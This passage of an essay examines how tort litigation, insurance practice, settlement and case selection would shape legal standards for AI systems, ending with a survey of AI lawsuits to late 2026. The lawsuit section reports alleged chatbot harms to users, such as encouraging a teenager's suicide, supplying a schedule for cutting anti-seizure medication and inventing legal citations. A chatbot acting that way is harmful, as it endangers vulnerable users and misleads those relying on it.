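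The work of insurance adjusters partly supports the reply to the objection, because they apply something derived from the law to far more accidents than judges could. But what they pay can differ from what a court would order. According to Ross (1975), in *Insurance Claims Complaints*, adjusters stretched the liability rules in injury claims to allow for the nuisance and risk of a lawsuit. Some American states used to deny compensation to any victim whose own carelessness had contributed to the accident. *Comparative Negligence and Automobile Liability Insurance* records a common view that adjusters, lawyers, juries and even judges in those states quietly divided the loss according to fault instead.

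Small claims for damage to cars, however, could be rejected when a court might have upheld them. Ross studied 304 complaints to one large insurer. If two drivers told equally credible stories and there was no witness, company policy was to believe its own customer. A judge might have believed the other driver, but few of these claims were worth taking to court, so the company's own complaints procedure in effect gave the final decision on most small claims. Of 105 people who complained that the company had wrongly denied liability, 18% got more money, compared with 76% of the 77 who complained only about the amount of damages.

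Insurance also limits how much victims can recover. Baker describes the maximum payout under the policy as a cap on damages in practice for claims against all but the wealthiest defendants. By 2012, insurers had shifted much of the valuing of injuries from adjusters to software. In *Low Ball*, a report from a consumer advocacy group, Romano and Hunter (2012) warn that insurers can easily manipulate this software to underpay people.

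Insurance adjusters are the closest precedent for judging huge numbers of acts by reasonable care. They managed it by replacing that standard with cruder rules, and the companies that paid the claims had a large say in those rules. An automated reviewer of AI conduct would also risk relying on whatever is easy to check.

### How practice becomes law

Courts sometimes adopt practices that develop outside them. US civil rights law banned employment discrimination but left much unclear about what employers had to do to comply, so employers set up equal-opportunity policies and internal grievance procedures. In *When Organizations Rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) traced how courts adopted such practices, using a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999.

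Some opinions only mentioned these procedures, while others treated them as relevant to whether the employer had discriminated. At the furthest stage, judges deferred to the procedures. They inferred from the existence of a procedure that the employer had behaved fairly, without examining whether the procedure worked. Edelman and colleagues found that deference increased over time, and that it was most likely when the plaintiff had little power and when the judge had to rule on something about the organisation that nobody could observe directly.

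Something similar could happen with AI, where the relevant facts are often hard to observe. If most developers publish a safety policy and test their models before release, judges may come to treat those steps as reasonable care. Developers would then have set part of the standard themselves, whether or not the steps prevent harm.

Cautious behaviour can also make the law stricter. *Risk Aversion and Rights Accretion in Intellectual Property Law* (Gibson, 2007) describes how this happens in copyright. American law permits some copying without a licence as "fair use", but it is hard to predict what a court will consider fair, and the penalties for guessing wrong can be severe. A film-maker whose scene shows a poster may therefore buy a licence that a court would have said she didn't need.

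If enough film-makers pay for licences to show posters in their films, a market for those licences develops. Courts that decide whether a use is fair consider its effect on the market for the original, which can include lost licence fees. The next film-maker who doesn't pay then appears to deprive the copyright owner of normal income, so a court is more likely to rule against her. The licences and settlements that AI companies agree to could affect copyright law in the same way.

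Both processes complicate the idea that people bargain in the shadow of the law, because their bargains and procedures also help determine the law. When a court looks to common practice for guidance, that practice may have begun as a guess about how courts would rule.

### Penalties when few wrongdoers pay

Even people who know the law well may not follow it if they rarely have to pay for breaking it. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, work out how large the payments would need to be. Suppose a wrongdoer causes harm H and has to pay in a fraction p of cases. For the average payment to equal the harm, damages D in the cases where it does pay must be

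D = H/p.

If the harm is 100 and the wrongdoer pays in 5% of cases, damages D are 100/0.05, or 2,000. Of this, 100 compensates the victim and the other 1,900 makes up for the nineteen cases in which the wrongdoer paid nothing. If damages were only 100, the wrongdoer would expect to pay 5 for each 100 of harm.

In the New York hospital study, an estimated 1.53% of negligent injuries led to a claim. Even if every claim had succeeded, damages would have had to be about 65 times the harm in each case to equal the total harm from negligence. American courts are unlikely to award that much, because the US Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional.

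A negligence standard can work with lower damages, because someone who takes enough care pays nothing. Suppose a precaution costs 4 and reduces the chance of a harm of 100 from 10% to 5%. It is worth taking, since it prevents 5 of harm on average. If careless people pay damages of D in 5% of the cases where harm occurs, someone who skips the precaution expects to pay 0.10 × 0.05 × D, which exceeds the cost of the precaution when D is more than 800. Ordinary damages of 100 would be far too low, because the expected payment would be only 0.5.

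To set damages this way, a court would also need to know p, which it can't work out from its own files.

The calculation also assumes that everyone knows how much care is enough. In *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*, Craswell and Calfee (1986) showed that uncertainty about this has two opposing effects. A careless person may escape liability, which weakens the incentive to take care. But a little extra care reduces the risk that a court will find fault, which can encourage people to take more care than they should.

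An invented example shows both effects. A supermarket chooses how many times an hour to inspect its floor. Each inspection costs 10, and more inspections mean fewer falls. Three inspections an hour are best for society, because they minimize the combined cost of inspections and falls. The last three columns show what the supermarket expects to pay, including damages, if every injured shopper sues.

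| Inspections per hour | Expected harm from falls | Inspections plus harm | Shop's cost, clear standard of three | Shop's cost, slightly uncertain standard | Shop's cost, very uncertain standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 58 |
| 2 | 44 | 64 | 64 | 59.6 | 44.2 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 30 | 45 | 45 |
| 4 | 22 | 62 | 40 | 42.2 | 49.9 |
| 5 | 16 | 66 | 50 | 50 | 56.4 |

With the clear standard, the shop inspects three times an hour and never pays damages. With the slightly uncertain standard, its chance of being liable for a fall is 100% with one inspection, 90% with two, 50% with three, 10% with four and zero with five. The fourth inspection reduces this chance so much that the shop inspects four times, which is too many. With the very uncertain standard, each extra inspection lowers the chance by only five percentage points, from 60% with one inspection to 40% with five,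 so the shop does best with two, which is too few.

Having few decided cases can therefore make people either too careful or too careless. But if only one injured shopper in twenty sued, and damages stayed the same, the cheapest choice in the table would be one inspection an hour under all three standards. Rare lawsuits consistently lead to too little care, unless courts raise damages or something other than the law makes up for the missing suits.

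### What an AI system would have to follow

These studies show that the phrase "what the law requires" is ambiguous. Suppose a cow in Shasta County wanders across open range and eats a neighbour's unfenced hay. Under the rule courts apply, the cow's owner owes nothing. An insurance adjuster would probably ask whether the owner had been careless, without checking whether the range was open or closed. The neighbours would hold the owner responsible, though they might expect the victim to overlook a small loss.

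The choice between these answers would affect any measure of how often an AI agent breaks the law. For example, an agent might buy parts for a manufacturer and cancel orders when demand falls. An auditor who applied contract law strictly might record each cancellation as a breach, while the sales staff in Macaulay's study would have considered it normal business. A model trained on court opinions, as Nay proposes, might learn to demand lost profits from every customer who cancelled, and so drive customers away.

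Court decisions have the advantage that someone with public authority made them and usually gave reasons. The practices of adjusters and businesses cover far more conduct, but they can reflect bargaining power as much as any view of what is right. Ross's insurer also had a commercial reason to believe its own customers.

The pressures that make people behave well outside court also affect developers and models differently. A developer has money and can be sued, but with millions of users it faces a fairly predictable cost, rather than the small chance of a large bill faced by a driver who causes one accident. If its model harms 1,000 people by 100 each and 50 of them recover their losses, the developer pays 5,000 for 100,000 of harm. On those figures alone, it wouldn't pay 30,000 to prevent all of that harm.

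An insurer might require the change anyway. Baker and Swedloff, in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, list seven ways liability insurers regulate the people they cover, including pricing by risk, deciding whom to cover and advising on how to prevent losses. But insurers have less reason to care about harm that never leads to a claim, and cybersecurity insurance has a disappointing record.

Reputation should restrain a developer most when it sells to large businesses, which buy repeatedly and can share information about sellers like Macaulay's purchasing agents. It gives less protection to people who are not customers, such as a job applicant whom an employer's AI system unfairly rejects. The applicant may not know which company built the system, and has no future orders to withhold.

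None of these pressures applies to a model directly, as it does to a company. A model has no money to lose and buys no insurance, and the threat of a lawsuit can change its behaviour only through the people who train, instruct or deploy it. A model may well have learned neighbourly norms from what people write, but the ranchers also had neighbours who remembered what they had done. An agent that deals with a stranger once and keeps no record has no such reputation to protect. Giving agents lasting identities, with records that others could check before dealing with them, might recreate some of the pressure that report cards put on Macaulay's suppliers.

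## How selected cases shape the rules that courts announce

When an appeals court decides who should pay for a fall on a wet floor, its opinion also affects what the law requires of every other shop in the state. Unusual disputes might therefore produce unsuitable rules, even if judges decide each dispute correctly. Some economists have argued instead that the way disputes reach court tends to weed out bad rules.

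### Why bad rules might not last

In 1977, Paul Rubin and George Priest each published a theory of how judges could arrive at efficient rules without trying to. An efficient rule minimizes the combined cost of accidents and precautions. Inefficient rules waste money, so people have more reason to go to court over them, and each lawsuit gives a judge a chance to change the rule.

Suppose spills in a supermarket injure customers at a cost of $100,000 a year, and the shop could prevent them all by spending $40,000 a year on cleaning. If the law makes the shop pay for injuries, the shop will spend the $40,000. If the law doesn't, the shop will spend nothing and customers will bear the $100,000. Overturning the second, worse rule would save customers $100,000 a year, while overturning the first would save the shop only $40,000, so the worse rule should face more challenges.

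Now suppose that judges flip a coin to choose the rule. If the bad rule comes before a court in 20% of years, it has a 10% chance each year of giving way to the good one. If the good rule comes before a court in only 5% of years, it has a 2.5% chance of giving way to the bad one. In the long run, changes in the two directions must balance. If g is the share of the time that the good rule is in force, then

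g × 0.025 = (1 − g) × 0.10,

which gives g = 0.8. The good rule prevails 80% of the time, although no judge ever preferred it.

The court decisions would give a worse impression of the law, because the coin is fair and half of them announce the bad rule. The good rule is in force more often only because it is challenged every 20 years on average, while the bad rule is challenged every five.

This process can withstand considerable judicial bias. If judges chose the bad rule four times out of five, the good rule would still prevail half the time. But respect for precedent makes the process very slow. Suppose judges keep the existing rule in nine cases out of ten and choose at random in the tenth. The good rule's long-run share is still 80%, but a state that starts with the bad rule has only a 37% chance of having the good one after 50 years. Miceli (2008) found in a model of accident law that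 the long-run mix of rules depends on selective litigation, judicial bias and precedent together, and is not necessarily efficient.

A more basic difficulty is that somebody has to care about future cases. The injured shopper wants money for her wrist. If 50,000 customers share the benefit of a better rule, each gains $2 a year, and none of them will pay a lawyer to get it. But the shop bears the whole $40,000. Rubin recognised that if only one side expects to be in court again, the law will tend to move in that side's favour, whether or not the result is efficient.

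### Parties who choose their precedents

*Why the “Haves” Come Out Ahead* (Galanter, 1974) had already described how this could happen. It contrasts repeat players, such as insurers, with "one-shotters", such as accident victims and divorcing spouses, who rarely go to court but may have a great deal at stake when they do. A repeat player can benefit from both a good result in the case and a good rule for later cases, while a one-shotter has little use for the rule.

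A supermarket chain that fears a bad precedent can therefore offer the shopper a generous settlement, and she gladly gives up the chance to improve the law. The chain's lawyers then concentrate on the cases most likely to go well. Galanter expected precedents to favour repeat players as a result.

The coin-flip arithmetic applies here too. Suppose the chain challenges rules it dislikes in 20% of years. Suppose it also settles enough of the cases that threaten rules it likes to make courts reconsider those rules in only 5% of years. The chain will then have a favourable rule 80% of the time, however much that rule harms everyone else.

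Galanter takes one example from Macaulay's 1966 study of disputes between American car manufacturers and their dealers. Dealers who lost their franchises could sue under a law that required good faith. The manufacturers might spend $40,000 worth of lawyers' time on a case they could have settled for $10,000, because they wanted rulings to guide their staff in future. They could fight the cases where the facts were bad for the dealer and settle the others. This produced a series of decisions that favoured the manufacturers.

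Galanter called these ideas speculative and pointed out several limits. Only a small fraction of lawsuits involve disagreement about what the rule is. The employees who handle a company's cases may worry more about their own careers than about its long-run interests. Judges also have their own preferences and a legal tradition to follow, and a rule that favours one-shotters may make little difference if they can't afford to enforce it.

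The balance between the two sides has also changed. In *The Public Value of Settlement*, Issacharoff and Klonoff (2009) argue that plaintiffs now have repeat players of their own. Large law firms collect thousands of similar claims, share the work with other firms, and can afford to lose. The tobacco industry used to boast that it had never paid a penny in lawsuits over smoking injuries, but in 1997 and 1998 it settled with state governments for more than $240 billion. (Both scholars had worked on some of the cases they cite, and they first met on opposite sides of tobacco litigation.)

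This makes it less likely that precedents lean consistently towards defendants, but it doesn't make the decided cases representative, because a firm with thousands of claims also chooses which ones to push and in which court. Many of the firms' largest victories were settlements, which created few precedents about the defendants' conduct.

Precedents may also come to favor one side without anyone intending it. *Information, Litigation, and Common Law Evolution* (Hylton, 2005) presents a model in which the legal standard can drift towards the better-informed side even if judges don't try to help that side. AI companies could benefit from such a drift as well as from choosing their cases.

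### Conduct that courts never see

Gillian Hadfield argued in a 1992 article, *Bias in the Evolution of Legal Rules*, that even judges who wanted efficient rules would lack the information to find them. The existing rule affects how people behave, and therefore who ends up in court.

In an invented example, the law expects every shop to inspect its floor every ten minutes. Each inspection prevents $5 of harm on average, but it costs $2 at the 900 large shops and $12 at the 100 corner shops, which have only one employee each. The large shops comply and rarely face a lawsuit, so nearly all the defendants are corner shops. In nearly every case, the judge hears accurate evidence that inspections at the defendant's shop would cost more than twice as much as they would save.

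The judge might respond by relaxing the standard for all shops. Large shops might then stop making inspections that were well worth the cost. This could happen even if nobody misled the judge or settled cases to influence her, because the shops for which the old standard worked had no reason to appear in court.

A strict standard can also keep some activities from reaching court. If a company withdraws a useful medical chatbot for fear of liability, there will be no lawsuit about the patients it would have helped. A judge could infer some of this loss from expert evidence, but the parties to a lawsuit have little reason to pay for evidence about people outside it.

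### Settlement and the supply of decisions

In *Against Settlement*, Fiss (1984) describes judges as public officials whose job is to interpret the values in constitutions and statutes and bring reality closer to them. Judges can't go looking for opportunities to do this, so a settlement may deprive them of one. For example, the two sides in a lawsuit over a segregated school might agree on terms that keep the peace but leave the races unequal.

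Fiss also argued that unequal resources can make a settlement differ from the expected verdict. A poor plaintiff may be unable to pay for the information needed to predict the result, or may need money immediately. A defendant who knows that the plaintiff can't afford a trial can offer less. Judges can partly correct such imbalances at trial by asking their own questions or calling witnesses, but they have no similar role in most private settlement negotiations.

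Fiss doubted that these concerns apply to only a few lawsuits, a reply that supporters of settlement might make. He also thought it short-sighted to count a school desegregation case and a car accident case equally just because each has one docket number.

In *Whose Dispute Is It Anyway?*, Menkel-Meadow (1995) accuses critics of settlement of "litigation romanticism", meaning untested assumptions about what courts can do. Courts usually name a winner and award money, whereas the parties may prefer an apology or a new contract. Many settlements are also public. But after mediating car accident claims in Los Angeles for two months, she moved closer to Fiss's view in one respect. Even these small disputes raised public questions, such as whether drivers should have to slow down at a yellow light when hardly anyone does.

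More decisions might not produce clearer law. According to Menkel-Meadow, the philosopher David Luban shares some of Fiss's concerns but fears that too many decisions would give lawyers a confusing mass of inconsistent precedents. Luban would accept settlements if the public could see them and the facts behind them.

Publishing settlements would make more conduct visible, but news of them already spreads unevenly. According to research quoted in *Did You Hear About The Settlement Where…?*, news of private settlements gets out despite confidentiality agreements, and it spreads more widely when the payment exceeds what the claim would have been worth at trial. Lawyers who rely on what they hear may therefore overestimate what similar claims are worth. Forcing more cases to trial would avoid this problem, but courts would still decide only the disputes that people bring to them.

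### One rule in 461 decisions

The optimistic theory predicts that courts' rules will improve over time. *The Evolution of a Legal Rule* (Niblett, Posner and Shleifer, 2010) tested this prediction on a rule about financial losses. Posner, himself a judge, had argued since 1973 that judges have reasons to make efficient law.

Under the economic loss rule, people generally can't sue for negligence over a purely financial loss. If a builder installs windows carelessly and they let in the rain, the owner can't sue for negligence to recover the cost of reinstalling them, though she may have a contract claim. She can sue for negligence if the rain ruins her furniture. Niblett and colleagues think the rule is probably efficient in construction, where the two sides can usually agree beforehand who will bear such losses.

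For "The Evolution of a Legal Rule," Niblett, Posner and Shleifer read all 461 decisions they could find by state appeal courts from 1970 to 2005 on the economic loss rule in construction disputes. They recorded whether each court allowed an exception and, if so, which one. Perhaps efficient law would have no exceptions, or only those that most states accept, such as fraud. The courts did not settle on either version or any other.

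State courts converged somewhat in the first 25 years, but in the last decade they increasingly created exceptions that most other states rejected. Some states came to follow the rule more closely and others less. Courts also reached contradictory results in cases that looked nearly identical. The law's development depended partly on which claims plaintiffs chose to make and on the relative economic power of the two sides, which fits Galanter's account better than Rubin's or Priest's.

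Niblett and colleagues thought the selection of cases for appeal could not have hidden a real improvement in the law, because they took the rule from each opinion instead of inferring it from who won. This avoids the problem with win rates, but counting opinions can still be misleading. In the coin-flip example, half of the decisions announce the bad rule even when the good one is in force 80% of the time. Frequent challenges to bad rules could therefore make the law look less settled than it is, though they are a weaker explanation for the growing differences between states.

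The study covers one rule in one industry, and that rule lies on the disputed border between contract law and negligence. Niblett and colleagues expect courts to agree faster on less controversial rules. Still, courts did not settle how the law treats badly installed windows in 35 years and 461 decisions, so a few decisions a year seem unlikely to settle what reasonable care means for AI agents.

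### When one case stands for many

Lawyers have traditionally seen it as an advantage that judges make law while deciding real disputes. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, praised the common law in 1870 for deciding the case first and finding the principle afterwards. Schauer (2006), in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?*, argues that making law this way may be a weakness. Holmes worried that famous cases distort the law but regarded them as exceptions, while Schauer worries that ordinary cases distort it too.

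A lawsuit over a shopper's fall involves one shopper and one shop, but as Schauer points out, the legal rule a court announces in deciding it covers many people and many sets of facts. The judge chooses that rule while concentrating on a single example. Schauer argues that this makes the example and its most striking features seem more typical than they are.

Schauer and Zeckhauser, in *The Trouble with Cases*, explain the mistake using research on decision-making. People tend to judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. They also tend to assume, without checking, that an example is representative. A judge can get every fact of the case right and still make both mistakes about the wider field.

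Suppose a video shows three employees walking past a puddle in a shop over two hours before a child falls. The shop clearly deserves to lose. With the video in mind, the judge might write that a shop must have someone watching every aisle at all times. But if staff mop up most spills within minutes, most shops would be paying for a precaution they hardly need. The judge could have ruled against the shop by holding only that two hours was too long.

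Rachlinski contrasts courts, which build law one dispute at a time, with legislatures, which start from general principles. The two sometimes reach different answers. Many state legislatures have set a fixed cap on liability for civil wrongs, but no court ever has. This difference doesn't show which is right, because a judge who meets a badly injured person may give that person too much weight, and a legislator who looks at insurance costs may give injured people too little.

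Sherwin, in *Judges as Rulemakers*, finds Schauer persuasive about these risks but suspects that he is too hard on the common law, at least in its traditional form. A judge who follows precedent compares her own case with earlier ones, so she has more than one example in mind. Later judges can also limit a rule that turns out to be too broad. Niblett and colleagues cite a model by Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer in which courts do this by distinguishing new cases from old ones instead of overruling them. In the model, the law keeps what earlier judges learned and improves on average.

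Case-by-case reasoning can correct a rule drawn from one strange case if more ordinary cases follow. It works less well if the later cases are unusual in the same way. For example, if twenty decisions all concern shops where somebody ignored a puddle for hours, the next judge can learn little from them about how most shops clean their floors.

### Cases too easy to litigate

In *Easy Cases* (1985), Schauer argued that scholars who study only litigated disputes exaggerate how uncertain the law is. Most applications of a law never lead to litigation because the answer is clear. For example, the US Constitution gives each state two senators, so nobody asks a court whether a state may have a third.

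Legal standards are often clear about some conduct even without precedents. A lawyer does not need a precedent to know that a driver should not read a novel on the motorway. If most conduct is this clear, a standard can govern it without any court decisions. The shortage of precedents then matters mainly near the decision threshold, where most trials also arise in Priest and Klein's model.

A lack of lawsuits over some conduct doesn't prove that the conduct is easy to judge, because many victims never notice the harm or never sue. Treating it as an easy case requires another reason, such as wide agreement among people who know the field.

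People know how driving works and what human attention is like, so they agree that drivers shouldn't read novels while driving. They have less experience with anything like an AI agent that watches 1,000 shops at once. Some questions about the agent are still easy, such as whether it may switch off the cameras during opening hours to save electricity. Others, such as whether it may leave a small puddle for four minutes while a cleaner deals with a larger one, may look easy only because nobody has had to answer them.

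### When to fix the content in advance

If courts can't supply enough good precedents, someone could write more specific rules beforehand. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) explains when this is worthwhile. A rule usually takes more work to write than a standard, because lawmakers have to investigate in advance, but less work to apply, because people need less advice before they act and courts need less time afterwards.

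Lawmakers pay the cost of writing a rule once, but people pay the cost of applying the law every time they use it. Rules therefore tend to be better for frequent conduct and standards for rare conduct. If F is the extra cost of writing a rule, s is the cost of applying a standard once and r is the cost of applying the rule once, the rule is cheaper overall when the number of uses, n, satisfies

n > F/(s − r).

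Suppose a rule costs $2 million to write, and a person pays $10 for advice about the rule but would pay $50 for advice about a standard. The rule saves $40 per use, so it breaks even at 50,000 uses. These uses don't have to be court cases, because people who want to comply have to work out what the law requires even if nobody ever sues them. Frequent conduct can therefore justify a rule even if courts almost never see it.

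Software might apply the law far more cheaply. The table uses assumed costs of one cent to apply a standard and a tenth of a cent to apply a rule. The rule's costs also include the $2 million for writing it.

| Number of uses | Standard, applied by people | Rule, applied by people | Standard, applied by software | Rule, applied by software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $50,000 | $2.01 million | $10 | $2 million |
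| 50,000 | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | $500 | $2 million |
| 1 billion | $50 billion | $10 billion | $10 million | $3 million |

Cheap software raises the break-even point from 50,000 uses to about 222 million, so the rule is still cheaper for a billion uses. The cleaning agent makes 720,000 decisions a day and would reach that point in about ten months. If the software could apply the standard for a fifth of a cent, the break-even point would be two billion, and the standard would be cheaper for a billion uses. Kaplow's argument favours rules for most conduct that AI systems repeat on a huge scale, but less strongly as automated judgment becomes cheaper.

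The value of a rule also depends on whether the billion acts are alike. If they span a million kinds of situation, each kind arises only 1,000 times, and a separate rule for each kind would cost $2 million while saving only $9 in software costs. Rules are therefore most useful for situations that AI systems meet constantly, while standards remain useful for the many uncommon ones.

A badly designed rule can cost more than it saves. Suppose a fixed inspection interval causes one more mistake in every 10,000 decisions than the standard would, and each mistake costs $100. The extra mistakes would add one cent to the average cost of a decision, more than the 0.9 cents saved by applying the rule, so the rule would not be worthwhile however often it was used. Kaplow noted that lawmakers can write detailed rules with exceptions, but this adds to the initial cost.

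Anyone who relies on software to apply a standard cheaply also assumes that the software has learned fairly accurately what the standard requires. If it learned reasonable care from a skewed set of court decisions, it could make the same mistake a billion times.

A court could also settle part of the content by ruling that a particular delay was too long. But if the ruling came four years after the fall, the cleaning agent would have made more than a billion decisions in the meantime.

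A regulator could act sooner and collect data from all 1,000 shops before choosing an inspection interval, whereas a judge depends mostly on the evidence the two sides present. But regulators don't always use this advantage. Schauer and Zeckhauser warn that lawmakers increasingly write rules in response to notorious events, which are often as unrepresentative as the cases that reach court.

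## The court record on AI systems so far

Since chatbots came into wide use in late 2022, people have sued the companies behind them over suicides, a mass shooting, medical advice and copied books. Moen (2026) reviewed federal dockets and attorneys general's websites in *ai chatbot lawsuits* and reported that, as of 25 October 2026, no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

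### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The only substantive ruling Moen found came in a case about Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app where users talk with invented characters. On 22 October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders, Google and Google's parent, Alphabet, in a federal court in Florida. She alleged that the app had caused his death, and her claims included negligence, wrongful death and product liability. In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) said the company had designed its chatbots to seem human, gain children's trust and keep them engaged.

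The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case. They argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred every claim, and that the app was not a "product" in the legal sense. Google added that it had neither made nor distributed the app.

On 20 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway signed an order letting most of the claims proceed. She dismissed Alphabet from the case, along with a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. A judge at this stage takes the plaintiff's allegations as true, so Conway did not decide what the chatbots had said to Setzer or whether the company had been careless.

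On free speech, Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. She also addressed whether its output is speech but left the question open, writing that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. Observers have misread this. Courthouse News reported her as saying that the company's language models are not speech, while Jamison and Chelle (2026), in *America's AI Rules Are Being Written in Courtrooms*, wrote that the decision did not address the question.

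She also held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as the alleged lack of age checks and reporting tools. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* explains that this holding did not extend to the ideas or expressions within the app. A reckless reply to a distressed teenager might therefore not count as a defect.

A defendant who loses a motion to dismiss usually cannot appeal until the case ends. Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal immediately. The free-speech group FIRE supported the request, warning in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that higher courts might otherwise not consider the speech question for years, if ever.

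Garcia's case against Google and Character.AI ended in a settlement. On 7 January 2026, the parties told the court they had reached a "mediated settlement in principle", according to AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026). The settlement also covered lawsuits in Colorado, New York and Texas. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the Florida court dismissed Garcia's case but gave the two sides 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen the case.

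Finalising the settlement took nine months. Moen reports that a California probate court approved a "global settlement" with many claimants in July, and that a referee approved the individual settlements on 11 October. Garcia's side permanently dismissed her case on 15 October. The terms do not appear on the docket.

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, the day after the referee's approval. It blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The company estimated its assets and its liabilities each at between $50 million and $100 million, according to KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million*. A family that had held out for a trial might have won a judgment that the company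 couldn't fully pay, although Google was also a defendant.

After two years, the case had produced one important ruling, on whether it could continue. It had not established how a careful company should handle a 14-year-old who confides in a chatbot.

### The families' suits against OpenAI

Even so, the order probably encouraged other plaintiffs. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman predicted that it would lead lawyers to bring more cases and warned that such early victories might give them false hope.

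Many of the newer suits are against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law had helped file a dozen complaints in California's state courts before it filed four more in San Francisco on 14 October 2026. The courts have combined many of these suits in one coordinated proceeding.

In one of the new suits, Tech Justice Law (2026) alleges that OpenAI's negligence led to the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. In another, described in Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, parents say that ChatGPT gave their daughter a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive.

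OpenAI is also defending a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. A ruling on that argument could affect many other conversations in which a user hints at violence, but the court could accept the argument without considering how ChatGPT behaved.

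### Copyright and driver assistance

Authors have obtained far more money than bereaved families are known to have received. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors brought a class action (a lawsuit on behalf of many people with similar claims) over books Anthropic used to train its models. The case ended in a $1.5 billion settlement. Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *Don’t Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*, calls *Bartz* the only copyright ruling so far to result in major liability for an AI company.

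Judge William Alsup ruled against Anthropic on the narrow ground that it had pirated books. He treated training a model on books as fair use. The case is therefore a warning about how companies obtain their data, but it provides no guidance on how a model should behave once people are using it.

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 over the use of its articles. By May 2026 the docket had more than 1,300 entries, many of them about access to training data and to records of users' conversations. Wilf-Townsend thought the case was still far from resolved in the trial court. He cites a count of 105 copyright suits filed against AI companies.

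In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash in Florida that killed a 22-year-old woman and badly injured her boyfriend. The driver had switched on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software, and was reaching for a phone he had dropped. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

The cases before and after the Miami verdict illustrate selection on a small scale. Tesla had won two jury trials over Autopilot in California in 2023. In 2024, it settled a suit over the death of an Apple engineer just before trial. The month after the Miami verdict, it settled another California suit, over a crash that killed a 15-year-old, also shortly before trial. We would expect this pattern from a company that settles the cases it most fears losing, but there are too few cases to establish that this was Tesla's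 reason.

Social media companies face thousands of claims that their products harm children, and have also settled after losing at trial. Wilf-Townsend mentions major verdicts against Meta and Google in California and New Mexico. Later in 2026, Meta settled a case due for trial in November (CBS News, *Meta settles lawsuit alleging that social media is addictive, averting November trial*). Snap then settled during jury selection (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*).

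That trial was supposed to be a "bellwether", a test case that a court tries early to help everyone learn what similar claims are worth. Bellwethers partly correct for unrepresentative trials because a court can try to pick typical cases, but it can't stop the parties from settling them.

### Which harms find a plaintiff

Most of the plaintiffs so far have lost someone, suffered a serious injury or owned valuable copyrights, largely because smaller claims aren't worth the cost of suing. If a chatbot's bad tax advice costs 10,000 people $300 each, the total harm is $3 million, but no lawyer would take one of these claims for a share of $300.

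A class action can combine small claims, and the authors in *Bartz* used one. They had some advantages over the taxpayers. A list of pirated books makes it fairly easy to identify who was harmed, and American copyright law lets courts award a minimum sum for each work without proof of the copyright owner's losses. The taxpayers would have received different advice in different conversations, and each might have to show that they relied on it.

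In October 2026, a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action over OpenAI's collection of children's data. R Street Institute's *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership* lists several legal obstacles to claims like theirs, though these don't keep out every such claim. Courts often refuse to certify a class when the harms are diffuse. To have standing, plaintiffs must also show that they suffered a real injury themselves, which is difficult when the injury is a loss of privacy or an increased risk of harm.

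Arbitration clauses are another obstacle. Under these contract terms, customers agree to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Arbitrators' decisions are usually confidential and create no precedent. The clauses often rule out class actions, so a customer with a small claim may have no practical way to pursue it.

Courts don't always enforce arbitration agreements. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a federal judge refused to send ChatGPT users' claims to arbitration but dismissed their antitrust claim.

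An arbitration clause generally binds only people who accepted the contract. The woman killed in the Florida crash had no agreement with Tesla about its software, and most authors had none with Anthropic. To the extent that these clauses keep customers' claims out of court, the court record will be skewed toward harm to strangers, even if customers suffer most of the harm.

Harms that nobody notices are less likely to reach a court. In *EEOC v. iTutorGroup*, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law sued a tutoring company for using hiring software that screened out older applicants, and the company settled. According to the agency's complaint, one woman discovered the problem when she reapplied with a later date of birth and got an interview. Few rejected applicants would think to try this.

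Judges have ruled in hundreds of cases on court papers that contained citations invented by a chatbot. These errors come to light without anyone suing over them, because the judge or the opposing lawyer looks up the citation and finds that the case doesn't exist. Courts have therefore learned a good deal about how chatbots mislead lawyers. Engineers and accountants may get equally false answers, but judges don't routinely check their work.

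### Who holds the evidence

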